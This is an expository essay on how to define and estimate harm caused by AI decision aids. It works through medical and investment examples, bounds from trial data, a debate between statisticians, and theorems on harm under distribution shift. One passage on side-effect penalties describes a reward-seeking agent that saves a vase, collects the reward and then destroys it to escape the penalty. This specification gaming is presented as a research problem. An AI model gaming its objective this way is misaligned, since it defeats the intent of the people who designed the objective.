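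Doctors can often measure a person's earlier state directly, but using it as the reference attributes the course of the disease to whatever the doctor did. All patients begin alive, so the half who die without treatment count as worse off than before even if the doctor does nothing. The earlier state is therefore a reasonable reference for people who would otherwise have stayed as they were, such as healthy people who receive a vaccine, but a poor one for patients whose condition is already getting worse.

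### The missed tumour

In the dispute over the missed brain tumour, the family's preferred reference is the status quo, meaning what would have continued if nobody had introduced the system. The hospital accepts only comparisons with outcomes that could have occurred under its policy of using the system.

Some invented numbers help separate the two claims. Suppose that human readers find 80% of operable tumours and the system finds 90%, that patients live if and only if someone finds the tumour, and that the system's mistakes are unrelated to the humans' mistakes. Among 100 patients with operable tumours, the system misses 10, of whom human readers would have saved 8. It also finds 18 tumours that human readers would have missed. The system therefore saves 10 more patients than human readers would, but a patient who dies because it missed his tumour would have had an 80% chance of living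 with human readers.

The hospital's proposed comparison can be read in the two ways described above. If it means the same patient under the same policy, the system misses the tumour again and the harm is zero, but it would be zero for any system, however bad. If it means a random patient with an operable tumour under the policy, nine in ten such patients live and this one died, so the harm is 0.9, higher than the 0.8 in the family's own comparison.

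Neither reading captures the hospital's point that the system saves more people. That claim is about expected utility, with human readers as the reference, and it supports adopting the system. It can be true even if, as the family claims, this patient died because of that decision. Beckers and colleagues represent the dispute as a disagreement about the default and do not try to settle it. If the question of whether to adopt the system is separated from the question of what it did to this patient, the hospital could concede the family's point and keep its policy, though it might then owe compensation.

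### When a system acts again and again

An aid that adjusts a dose every day, or manages someone's savings for years, makes many decisions. "If it had done nothing" could then mean that it had never acted, or only that it had skipped its latest action.

AI safety researchers met this problem while trying to stop artificial agents from causing side effects. Their method penalises an agent for the difference between the actual state of the world and a baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues compared several baselines in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for every change, including those it didn't cause, so it interferes to prevent those too. Using the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted removes this problem but introduces another, which they call offsetting.

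*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) illustrates offsetting with an agent that earns a reward for saving a vase from breaking. If the reference is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the vase breaks, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays whole. It may therefore save the vase, collect the reward and then get rid of the vase. The paper instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent is penalised once for the rescue and not for leaving the vase alone afterwards.

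*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) writes the two baselines as

- inaction from the start: T(sₜ | s₀, π),
- inaction at each step: T(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, π).

Here π is the policy of always doing nothing, and T gives the probabilities of the states at time t when the agent follows that policy from the starting state s₀ or from the previous state sₜ₋₁.

Counterfactual harm differs from these penalties because it counts only losses to the user. Rescuing the vase would be a benefit, and a harm-averse agent would have no reason to break it afterwards. But the choice of baseline still matters. Suppose an assistant moves $1,000 of Alice's savings into shares, which rise to $1,500 and would have stayed there. The assistant then loses $500 on a foolish trade. Alice now has $1,000, the same as if the assistant had never acted, so it has done no harm relative to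 inaction from the start. But the trade did $500 of harm if the reference is inaction at each step. With inaction from the start as the reference, an assistant that has made gains for a user can later lose them through bad decisions without penalty.

Comparing step by step has the opposite fault, because it can miss the later effects of an earlier mistake. Suppose instead that the shares fall to $700 in the first month and $600 in the second, and the assistant does nothing after its first step. That step cost Alice $300 in the first month. The assistant's harm for the second month is zero because it did nothing, so the total leaves out the further $100 loss. Krakovna and colleagues account for delayed effects by projecting both the actual and baseline states forward, assuming that the agent does nothing more. With that correction, the full $400 loss is attributed to the first step.

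*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* points out that offsetting is sometimes desirable. An agent should repair damage it has caused, even though it should not undo its own task. A stepwise measure treats the earlier damage as part of the starting point for the new decision, so it gives a harm-averse assistant no credit for a repair beyond its ordinary benefit.

The same paper observes that neither form of inaction is always safe. This matters most for systems people already depend on. If an aid controls a patient's insulin pump, for example, doing nothing at the next step could kill her, and almost any dose would look harmless by comparison. The previous dose, or the dose a competent doctor would choose, would be a stricter reference.

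Most later work still makes the comparison at each step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction for the reasons given above, and penalises only negative effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces inaction with another action available at the same step, and measures harm to a person by how much better her outcome at that step would have been under that action. A drug that relieves pain today but causes damage next year would count as harmless on this measure, unless today's outcome includes an estimate of the later damage.

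### Who chooses the reference

Richens and colleagues leave the choice of reference to the practitioner, like the choice of a control treatment in a trial. Beckers and colleagues also give no method for choosing a default. Both are right that a formula cannot determine what Bob was entitled to. But whoever chooses the reference often has an interest in the result. For example, if a hospital chooses its current practice as the reference, that practice will count as harmless.

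A manufacturer can also influence the comparison, because the design of its product determines which alternatives are included. In Beckers and colleagues' example of the autonomous car that steers into the safety fence, the manufacturer has adopted a standard that gives drivers ten seconds to take control. The collision is only eight seconds away, so the manufacturer has excluded alerting the driver and limited the car to hitting the fence or carrying on.

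Expectations can shift too. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people chose differently between the same gambles depending on whether the experimenters presented the setting as low-value or high-value. Rigoli and colleagues think the setting changed how much people valued the money. Beckers and colleagues suggest that it may have changed the default against which people judged the money, and say that further experiments would be needed to tell the two explanations apart. If the default did change, a seller could make its product appear less harmful by lowering customers' expectations.

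People who agree on a reference may still disagree about whose estimate of harm to use. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of an AI's decision as how much higher expected utility would have been under a stated default decision, according to the AI's own beliefs. The paper proves that the AI's observed behaviour narrows the range of beliefs it could hold about that harm, so outsiders can estimate those beliefs approximately once they have specified the default decision.

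Legislation could settle some of these questions in advance, but the European Union's AI Act largely leaves them open. The proposal that Beckers and colleagues examined classified systems as high-risk partly by the severity and probability of the harm they might cause. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines "risk" in Article 3 as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it does not define "harm" or provide a general reference for measuring it. The ban on manipulative systems in Article 5 covers techniques that cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, but this comparison applies only to the decision. The article also requires that significant harm result or be reasonably likely, without specifying what the person's situation should be compared with to judge that harm.

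A regulator could therefore require developers to name the reference before they collect any results, and to report results against at least one other reference that they did not choose. If a report on treatment 2 gave 0.10 against no treatment and 0.16 against treatment 1, doctors could use the figure that matched the choice they faced.

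## What trial and deployment data can show about harm

The figures of 0.10 and 0.16 for treatment 2 come from a model that specifies every patient's hidden traits. A hospital doesn't have such a model, so it has to use data from randomised trials and from deployment, where doctors and patients choose the treatment themselves.

A large, perfectly run trial can determine whether there is expected-utility harm but not whether there is counterfactual harm, because each patient gets only one of the two options. Enrolling more patients makes the averages more precise but doesn't reveal what would have happened to any patient under the other option.

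### The range a trial leaves open

Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients recover without treatment and 80% recover with it. Let h be the unknown share of patients who would recover without treatment but die with it. Given h, the two recovery rates determine the share of every other type of patient.

| Type of patient | Share |
|---|---|
| Killed by the treatment | h |
| Recovers either way | 0.5 − h |
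| Saved by the treatment | 0.3 + h |
| Dies either way | 0.2 − h |

The first two shares have to add up to 0.5, because both types recover without treatment. The middle two have to add up to 0.8, because both types recover with it. No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.2, and every value in that range produces the same trial results. The trial therefore cannot distinguish treatment 1, where h is 0, from treatment 2, where h is 0.1. It also cannot rule out a drug that kills 20% of patients and saves 50%.

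If p₀ is the recovery rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it, the general limits are

max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ h ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}.

The upper limit holds because a patient whom the treatment kills belongs both to the group that would recover untreated and to the group that would die if treated. The lower limit is above zero only if the treatment does worse on average than no treatment.

The uncertainty extends to a figure doctors use every day, the "number needed to treat", which is the number of patients they have to treat to prevent one death. Researchers usually calculate it as one divided by the difference in recovery rates, here 1/0.3 or about 3.3. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, object that this is right only if the treatment kills nobody. Treatment 2 saves 40% of patients, so its number needed to treat is 2.5. The trial alone shows only that the number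 lies between 2 and 3.3.

### Narrowing the range with patients' features

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls h the fraction negatively affected and shows how far recorded features, such as age or test results, can narrow its range. The method applies the same limits to each group of patients with the same features X, then averages over the groups. If μ(X, 0) and μ(X, 1) are a group's recovery rates without and with treatment, then

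E[max{0, μ(X, 0) − μ(X, 1)}] ≤ h ≤ E[min{μ(X, 0), 1 − μ(X, 1)}].

These bounds are sharp, which means that the data are compatible with every value between them.

As an example for the two treatments, suppose half of all patients have a certain blood marker, and that 90% of patients with the marker and 10% of those without it are robust, meaning they can survive the disease without treatment. Suppose also that the marker is unrelated to the other traits.

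| Treatment and group | Recovery untreated | Recovery treated | Range for share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1, marker | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0 to 0.04 |
| Treatment 1, no marker | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Treatment 2, marker | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Treatment 2, no marker | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 to 0.10 |

Averaged over the two groups, the range is 0 to 0.07 for treatment 1 and 0.05 to 0.15 for treatment 2. A trial that recorded the marker would therefore prove that treatment 2 kills at least 5% of patients. A weaker marker might not narrow the range. For example, if 80% of patients with it and 20% of those without it were robust, the range for treatment 2 would still be 0 to 0.2.

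Kallus proves that the range shrinks to a single value only if, in almost every group, the outcome is certain either with treatment or without it. A perfect test for robustness would meet this condition, but few medical tests predict survival with certainty.

The marker makes it possible to prove harm only because patients who have it do worse on treatment 2 than on no treatment. In general, the lower limit rises above zero only if some recognisable group does worse on average. Any counterfactual harm that a trial can prove is therefore also expected-utility harm to a group that doctors can identify. If each group receives the option that is better for it on average, the data can never prove that the choice harmed anyone.

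Kallus applied the bounds to a French experiment by Behaghel and colleagues, which compared standard support for unemployed people with counselling from public or private providers. Moving from private to public counselling slightly raised the share of people who found work within six months. The lower bound on the share harmed by this move was zero when calculated without personal features. Including those features raised it above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, although they were only weakly informative. Some people who would have found work with private counselling must therefore have failed to find it with public counselling, but nobody can say exactly who they were.

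Researchers have to estimate each group's recovery rates. Kallus's method is designed so that certain errors in these estimates leave the bounds valid but wider than necessary.

### Assumptions that give a single figure

A researcher who wants one number instead of a range has to add an assumption about how each patient's potential outcomes with and without treatment are related. The most common assumption, monotonicity, is that the treatment harms no one. This sets h, the share of patients harmed, to zero, so the share saved equals the difference in recovery rates.

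Another assumption is rank preservation, which means that treatment leaves people in the same order from worst outcome to best. If recovery is the only outcome and the treatment raises the recovery rate, everyone who would recover untreated also recovers treated, so h is again zero. Under counterfactual independence, the assumption that a person's treated and untreated outcomes are unrelated, h is 0.10.

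Monotonicity and rank preservation hold for treatment 1, and independence holds for treatment 2. The trial can't show which assumption to use, because all of them are compatible with recovery rates of 50% and 80%. Justifying any of them requires knowledge of how the treatment works.

Data can sometimes show that monotonicity is false, as with the blood marker. Mueller and Pearl give another check, which uses data on patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. If the drug harms no one, the overall recovery rate among these patients must lie between the trial's recovery rates for untreated and treated patients. A rate outside that range disproves monotonicity. Proving it takes an extreme result, such as a trial in which every treated patient recovers, so a rate inside the range isn't enough.

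### Combining a trial with people's own choices

Mueller and Pearl argue that records of such choices can show much more about harm when combined with a trial. In their main example, a trial of a drug for a deadly disease finds that 49% of both men and women survive with the drug and 21% survive without it. After the drug is approved, a survey finds that 70% of each sex take it. Among men, the survival rate is 70% both for those who take it and for those who don't. Among women, it is 27% for those who take it and 70% for those who don't.

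On its own, the survey would be badly misleading about expected-utility harm. Women who take the drug do much worse than women who avoid it, yet in the trial the drug more than doubled women's chance of survival. Mueller and Pearl suggest that many women who took it were already at an advanced stage of the disease. Records of a decision aid can mislead in the same way if the people who follow its advice differ from those who ignore it.

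The survey results, as shares of all men and all women, are as follows.

| Choice and result | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and survived | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Took the drug and died | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Avoided the drug and survived | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Avoided the drug and died | 0.09 | 0.09 |

According to the trial, 49% of men would survive if all of them took the drug. The men who chose the drug and survived already account for all of that 49%, so none of the men who avoided it would have survived on it. Similarly, 21% of men would survive if none took the drug, and the men who avoided it and survived already account for all of that 21%, so none of the men who took it would have survived without it. The drug therefore saved the 49% who chose it and survived, and would have killed the 21% who avoided it and survived.

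The same reasoning shows that no woman who took the drug would have survived without it. If all women took it, 51% would die. The women who took it and died already make up that 51%, so every woman who avoided it would have survived on it. The drug harms no women and saves 28%, made up of the 19% who took it and survived and the 9% who avoided it and died.

Mueller and Pearl chose numbers that narrow each range to a single value, but real data would usually leave a range. The calculation also assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same population, and that a person responds to the drug the same way whether she chose it or a researcher assigned it to her.

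They conclude that women should take the drug without hesitation, while men face a serious decision that the trial data alone did not reveal. They also want researchers to look for a marker that identifies the men the drug would kill. Withholding the drug from those men would raise survival among men to 70%.

### The case against using these probabilities

Dawid and Senn (*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, 2023) reproduce these results but deny that they should affect treatment. Suppose a doctor treats a patient only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. For men, the probability of benefit is 0.49, which is less than 3 × 0.21 = 0.63. She therefore withholds the drug, and 21% of her male patients survive instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical. They would instead treat whenever survival is more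 likely with treatment, given everything the doctor knows about the patient, a rule that saves at least as many people as any other based on the same information.

They also doubt that potential outcomes are real. They argue that unless the present state of the world fully determines the future, there may be no fact about whether a treated patient would have recovered without treatment.

A more practical objection is that data from different sources may not be comparable. In the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts differed markedly at the start, and even those on lumiracoxib had different results in each part. A trial and a survey are likely to differ more. Dawid and Senn think a trial can still show which treatment is better for new patients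 even if the exact recovery rates change, but Mueller and Pearl's method requires the exact rates. For example, if the trial had found that 45% of men survived on the drug, it would have contradicted the survey, in which men who took the drug and survived made up 49% of all men.

Mueller and Pearl acknowledge in a footnote that trials recruit selectively and that clinicians rarely assume people respond the same way inside and outside a trial. They treat both studies as ideal to explain the concept. That is reasonable for an introduction, but it does not answer the practical objection.

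In the example, following each man's own choice is better than treating all men or none. Every man in the survey whom the drug would save took it, and every man whom it would kill avoided it, so 70% survived. Dawid and Senn point out that a doctor who knows which option a man would choose should follow his choice. His preference is the marker that Mueller and Pearl were looking for, and average survival among men with each preference is enough to justify using it. This works only if new patients choose as those in the survey did, and hearing about the results might change their choices.

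In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) respond to Mueller and Pearl's objection to leaving counterfactuals out of decisions. They show that the counterfactual and expected-utility analyses always agree on whether there is harm. In the men's case, the combined data prove counterfactual harm and also show that men who would avoid the drug do worse on it on average. But agreeing that some men would be harmed doesn't settle how much weight to give that harm. Dawid and Senn would treat a man whose preference the doctor doesn't know, while a sufficiently harm-averse doctor would not.

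The remaining disagreement is about values. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) derives counterfactual utilities from axioms about preferences and argues, in reply to Dawid and Senn, that statisticians should not tell decision-makers which utilities to adopt.

### Deciding without knowing the exact harm

Dawid and Senn also object that the probabilities of benefit and harm usually remain unknown. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reply that a harm-averse doctor may not need exact figures. If her harm aversion is λ, she treats when the probability of benefit exceeds 1 + λ times the probability of harm. Because benefit minus harm equals the average gain, this is the same as treating when

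probability of harm < average gain / λ.

She therefore only needs to know that the upper limit on harm is below this threshold. Dawid and Senn give an example in which the trial results are again 49% and 21%, but data from a different survey limit the harm to between 0 and 0.12. With λ = 2, which matches their rule of three to one, the threshold is 0.28/2 = 0.14. The upper limit of 0.12 is below it, so the doctor should treat. In the shared example, the average gain is 0.3 and the upper limit on harm is 0.2, so the trial alone is enough to justify either treatment over no treatment for any λ below 1.5.

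At a higher λ, the trial may not settle which option is better. One response, which Sarvet and Stensrud attribute to Ben-Michael and colleagues, is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. With λ = 2 in the shared example, treating changes the harm-penalised utility by 0.3 − 2h, which lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The worst-case regret is therefore 0.1 for treating and 0.3 for withholding treatment, so this rule favours treating. Sarvet and Stensrud note that the rule departs from classical decision theory, which maximises expected utility.

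Watson and Beckers instead narrow the range with a weaker form of monotonicity. They assume that treatment never lowers a patient's chance of recovery, whatever her hidden traits, but allow luck to affect the outcome. They apply this assumption to the same trial results, combined with another survey. The upper limit on harm is 0.21 from the trial alone, 0.16 with the survey, and 0.115 with the assumption added. For a doctor with λ = 2, only the last is below the threshold of 0.14. As with ordinary monotonicity, data can disprove the assumption but cannot generally confirm it.

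Allowing for luck also means that a treatment can count as harming patients without worsening their chances. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without a pill. In Watson and Beckers's model, the two potential outcomes are independent in this case, so 25% of patients would recover without the pill and die with it, and these patients count as harmed. Watson and Beckers suggest that a decision-maker could take this background level of harm into account when choosing λ.

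### Which goals a trial can measure

A loss is a score for how bad a decision is, and a counterfactual loss can depend on all of a person's potential outcomes. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) prove that the expected counterfactual loss can be identified from data if and only if the loss is additive, meaning it is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and only one potential outcome. The result assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the decision and the outcomes, which holds when decisions are randomised.

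The shares in the first table show why this holds for a yes-or-no outcome. For each type of patient, let the gain be the amount by which treating her reduces the loss. When h rises by one percentage point, the groups killed and saved by the treatment each grow by one point, and the other two groups each shrink by one. The expected gain stays the same only if

gain(saved) + gain(killed) = gain(recovers either way) + gain(dies either way).

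Sarvet and Stensrud call the same condition "gain equality". The following goals apply it to a trial with recovery rates of 50% and 80%.

| Goal | Saved | Killed | Recovers either way | Dies either way | Expected gain from treating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count recoveries | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Also deduct 0.2 for treating anyone who would have recovered untreated | 1 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
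| Count each patient killed by the treatment twice | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 − h |

The deduction for unnecessary treatment satisfies additivity because it depends only on what would happen to the patient untreated, and the trial shows that it applies to half of all patients. Double-counting patients killed by the treatment violates additivity because identifying them requires both potential outcomes. With double-counting, the expected gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues violates additivity in the same way for any λ above zero.

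With only two options, an additive loss gives the same recommendations as some loss that ignores counterfactuals. For example, the second goal in the table is equivalent to valuing recovery at 1 with the drug and 1.2 without it. With three options, there may be no such equivalent. An additive loss could penalise leaving a patient untreated if treatment 1 would have cured her, and the choice between treatment 2 and no treatment would then depend partly on how well treatment 1 works.

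### Learning to avoid an estimated harm

A developer who wants to penalise harm directly has to supply information missing from the data. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this for systems that make a series of decisions. It begins with four invented patients who each have surgery or medication at two points. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but surgery is worse than medication in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and halves the harm rate.

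The harm rate of action a relative to a reference action a′, for people in state x, is

HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | X = x).

To estimate it, the method assumes that the recorded state captures everything that affects both the choice of action and what follows. It also assumes a copula, a formula that combines separate distributions into a joint one, with a correlation ρ that the developer sets in advance. If r is the average outcome, σ the standard deviation and Φ the same area under the normal curve as in the dosing formula, the usual version gives

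HR = Φ((r(a′) − r(a)) / s), where s² = σ(a)² + σ(a′)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(a′).

Suppose an action is better than the reference by 1 point on average, and outcomes under both have a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate is then 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5, and zero if ρ is 1 (rank preservation). The same data are compatible with all three rates. The paper acknowledges that data cannot identify ρ and recommends trying a range of values.

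The learning method first subtracts β times the estimated harm rate from each recorded outcome, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A standard algorithm then learns which actions produce the highest adjusted outcomes over time.

In simulations with 1,000 people and 20 decisions each, the resulting policy did less harm than the comparison policies. In one of the two settings, its average outcome was slightly below that of a policy that ignored harm. This harm could be measured directly because a simulation can generate both potential outcomes.

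The paper's next example is HIV treatment. The data contain monthly records over five years and four drug combinations, one of which is the reference. The paper describes this as a real-world application, but the 8,916 patients are synthetic. The ranges below cover ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Penalises harm, β = 3 | 5.317 to 5.701 | 0.122 to 0.130 |
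| Penalises harm, β = 5 | 5.085 to 5.246 | 0.081 to 0.113 |
| Penalises harm, β = 7 | 4.901 to 5.095 | 0.065 to 0.077 |
| Historical treatment | 3.345 | 0.383 |

With β = 7, the harm rate is 71% to 76% lower than under the policy that ignores harm, and the outcome is 16% to 19% lower. The paper calls the outcomes comparable, which seems to understate the difference.

These harm rates are weaker evidence than those from the simulations, because they come from the same formula that the policy learned to minimise. They show that the algorithm reduced its estimate of harm, but not that fewer patients would end up worse off. For the policy that ignores harm, the paper also reports a rate of 0.268 at every value of ρ, although its formula implies that the rate should change with ρ. The results therefore don't reliably show how much the advantage over that policy depends on the choice of ρ, the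 one assumption that can't be checked against the data.

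## Why the definitions come apart when the environment changes

Two hospitals can have identical recovery rates for each treatment, and therefore the same expected-utility harm, while counterfactual harm is zero in one and large in the other. Richens and colleagues argue from this difference that a decision aid cannot reliably avoid harming people unless it accounts for what would otherwise have happened to them.

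### Harm that buys nothing

The argument concerns decision aids that move from one environment to another. An environment is a structural causal model of the kind used for the two treatments. An outcome shift changes the equation for the outcome, the distribution of the traits that affect it, or both. For example, the equation changes if a manufacturer reformulates treatment 2 so that different patients react badly to it, and the distribution changes if the hospital opens a clinic in a region where the allergy is more common. The user's utility function stays the same in either case.

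An action a is strictly harmful in context x if there is another action a′ with

E[U | a′, x] ≥ E[U | a, x] and E[h | a′, x] < E[h | a, x].

In words, switching to a′ would reduce expected harm without lowering expected utility. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful in the shared example, because treatment 1 has the same recovery rate and kills nobody. This standard is weak, because if treatment 2 cured 80.1% of patients instead of 80%, it would no longer be strictly harmful, although it would still kill almost 10% of patients who would have lived untreated.

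An objective, the quantity the aid maximises, is strictly harmful in an environment if at least one policy that maximises it sometimes takes a strictly harmful action. The two treatments have the same expected utility, so giving everyone treatment 2 maximises it. Expected utility therefore counts as strictly harmful here, even though an aid that broke the tie in favour of treatment 1 would harm nobody.

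A factual objective assigns a score J(a, x, y) to each combination of action, context and realised outcome, and the aid picks the action with the highest average score. Examples include expected utility, financial costs, reinforcement learning rewards, and scores that developers fit to human feedback.

### Three theorems

Richens and colleagues prove the guarantee for harm-averse agents mentioned earlier as their Theorem 2. Harm-penalised utility is not strictly harmful in any environment, for any utility function, default action or λ above zero. The proof is that if an action a′ has at least as much expected utility as a and less expected harm, its penalised utility is higher, so a cannot maximise penalised utility.

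The other two theorems need a condition called outcome dependence. Utility is outcome dependent for a set of actions if the best result of each action is better than the worst result of every other. This holds for the two treatments when only survival matters, since living is better than dying whichever drug the patient took. It would fail for someone who would rather die treated than live untreated. When it fails, one action is at least as good as another whatever happens, so information about outcomes can't change that.

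- Theorem 3: if, in some context, utility is outcome dependent for the default action and one other action, then some outcome shift makes expected utility strictly harmful.
- Theorem 4: if, in some context, utility is outcome dependent for the default action and two other actions, then for every factual objective some outcome shift makes that objective strictly harmful.

Retraining does not help. The aid may learn every outcome rate in the new environment perfectly, as long as the scores J stay fixed.

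### Swapping the two drugs

For example, suppose the drugs exchange mechanisms in a new environment. Treatment 1 now kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it and cures everyone else, while treatment 2 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The reference is still to give no treatment.

| | Recovery, treatment 1 | Recovery, treatment 2 | Harm, treatment 1 | Harm, treatment 2 |
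|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| After the swap | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

The average score of treatment a is 0.8 × J(a, recovers) + 0.2 × J(a, dies), which is the same before and after the swap. If treatment 1 scores higher, it does so in both environments, even though it is the strictly harmful choice after the swap. If treatment 2 scores higher, the objective favours the harmful treatment in the original environment. If the two scores are equal, the objective does not rule out the harmful treatment in either environment.

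A developer might try to build harm aversion into the scores. Suppose doctors object to deaths from treatment 2, so she scores those at −0.5 and all other deaths at 0. Treatment 1 then averages 0.8 and treatment 2 averages 0.7, so in the original environment the aid recommends treatment 1, as the doctors wanted. After the swap it still recommends treatment 1, although the reason for the penalty no longer applies. The penalty can also make the aid worse than one that only counts survivors. If treatment 2 improved to an 86% recovery rate after the swap, it would still average only 0.79, and the aid would keep recommending treatment 1, which cures fewer people and kills some who would have lived.

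The general proof adjusts the joint distribution directly, keeping the recovery rates fixed and varying the share killed, which can be anything from 0 to 0.2 at the rates in the example. The proof of Theorem 4 applies this to one of two actions with equal expected utility and equal expected harm, making it more harmful than the other in one version of the environment and less harmful in another. A factual objective ranks the two actions the same way in both versions, so it ranks them wrongly in at least one.

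### Gaps in the proofs

The proofs in the appendix restrict the actions available to the agent, but the theorems do not state this assumption, and an outcome shift, as defined, removes no actions. Suppose an objective scores 1 for the default action and 0 for anything else. If all actions remain available, the aid always picks the default, whose expected harm is zero, so no alternative can be less harmful and the objective is never strictly harmful. Theorem 4 therefore holds only if the shift can also limit the available actions, for example to a choice between two drugs when leaving the patient untreated is not allowed. Always picking the default can still be a poor policy, since in the shared example it lets half of the patients die.

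A more useful exception arises when the default has a guaranteed result. Suppose the reference for Alice's investment is to keep her $80 in cash. The harm of any investment is then the amount by which its return falls short of $80, which can be calculated from the realised outcome. The score "return minus λ times any shortfall below $80" is factual, and its average equals harm-penalised utility in every environment, so by Theorem 2 it is never strictly harmful. Outcome dependence still holds if each investment can end above or below $80. The appendix assumes that utility under the default varies with the outcome, but the definition of outcome dependence does not require this. With this added assumption and the restriction on the menu, the argument for Theorem 4 holds.

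If one grants the restricted menu, Theorem 3 withstands both objections, but it applies only to exact ties. An aid that maximises expected utility never rejects an action with higher expected utility, so its choice can be strictly harmful only when another action has the same expected utility. Any slight change in the recovery rates would break the tie. The cases that matter in practice are near-ties, where the aid accepts a great deal of harm for a tiny gain in expected utility. The definition of strict harm excludes these cases, but any agent with more than a little harm aversion would object to them. If treatment 2 had a recovery rate of 80.1%, for example, an agent would object to it once its harm aversion, λ, exceeded about 0.01.

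### A cautious dosing rule

Richens and colleagues add an example with a more realistic objective. In their aripiprazole model, a developer worried about bad responses could maximise the average improvement minus β times the variance. This rule gives a dose below 19.3 mg a day, the dose with the best average improvement. Doses slightly below 19.3 mg also have less expected harm, so the rule looks like a safe substitute for harm aversion.

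In the shifted environment, outcomes vary widely between untreated patients, and the drug reduces this variation. The outcome gains an extra term η(10 − 0.5a), where a is the daily dose in milligrams and η varies between patients with a standard normal distribution. This term's standard deviation is 10 points without the drug and close to zero near 20 mg. Richens and colleagues state that, for any positive β, the variance-averse rule now picks a dose with less average improvement and more expected harm than 19.3 mg, which makes it strictly harmful.

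Whether this is true depends on how η relates to the other differences between patients. When β is very large, the rule picks the dose with the least variance, about 16.7 mg, where the average improvement is 10.25 points instead of 10.40. The published parameters give these values for expected harm, in points on the symptom scale.

| Assumption about the variation | Harm at 19.3 mg | Harm at 16.7 mg |
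|---|---|---|
| A single trait drives all of it | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| η is independent of the response to the drug | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The first row uses the same formula as the original dosing calculation and supports the claim. The claim reverses in the second row, which treats η as a separate trait, the natural reading of the text. Patients with a high η would have done well untreated, and the drug removes more of that advantage as the dose increases.

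Both assumptions produce the same distribution of outcomes at every dose, so no trial of the drug could show which is correct. Yet the same rule choosing the same dose is strictly harmful under only one of them. The example also shows how easily a modeller can choose a joint distribution without noticing.

### What the theorems leave open

Theorems 3 and 4 prove that a harmful shift exists but do not estimate how likely one is. The paper's abstract describes standard algorithms as "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies following distributional shifts", which is broader than the main text's "certain distributional shifts". The proofs construct a shift specifically to make a given objective fail, with every outcome at the best or worst extreme and expected utilities exactly equal. A change of hospital would not be designed to do this. The drug swap is plausible, however, and would not show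 up in the recovery rates that a hospital normally monitors.

A more serious limitation is that the harm-averse agent in Theorem 2 knows the causal model. It switches to treatment 2 after the swap because it is told that the mechanisms have changed. An agent with only the recovery rates could not detect the change, so whatever its objective, it would give the same recommendation in both environments and permit the needlessly harmful drug in at least one of them. Conversely, a developer who knew about the swap could rewrite the scores J for the new environment. Much of the harm-averse agent's advantage therefore comes from better information. The benefit of harm-penalised utility is that nobody has to rewrite the objective when that information arrives.

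Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the true model is unlikely to be available in complex settings. They suggest using the highest harm compatible with the data instead, which protects the agent against underestimating harm and ensures that no action exceeds its accepted ratio of harm to benefit. That upper limit is 0.2 for both treatments in both environments, so an agent using it is also indifferent between the treatments and still can't identify the drug that kills nobody.

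Dawid and Senn reject counterfactual probabilities as a basis for treatment, and would presumably see the swap as support for their position. If no record of outcomes can distinguish the two environments, they can ask why the difference should affect anyone's treatment. A harm-averse doctor can answer that other evidence may distinguish them. A pathologist may be able to tell an allergic death from a death caused by the disease, and a laboratory may find out which patients have the allergy.

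Such evidence would also help a factual objective. If the recorded outcome included the cause of death, the developer could penalise allergic deaths after either drug, and the aid would respond correctly to the swap. But the cause of death does not show whether the patient would have survived untreated. A penalty on allergic deaths would apply equally to a drug that kills only patients who would have died anyway and to one that kills only patients who would have lived. More detailed outcomes reduce the number of shifts that can mislead an aid, but some remain.

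### Aids that bring about their own forecasts

The environment can also change because of the aid itself. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) explain in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that an aid can change the outcomes it was built to predict. It does this by changing who gets treated. Each patient would still respond to treatment exactly as before, so this is not an outcome shift in the earlier sense.

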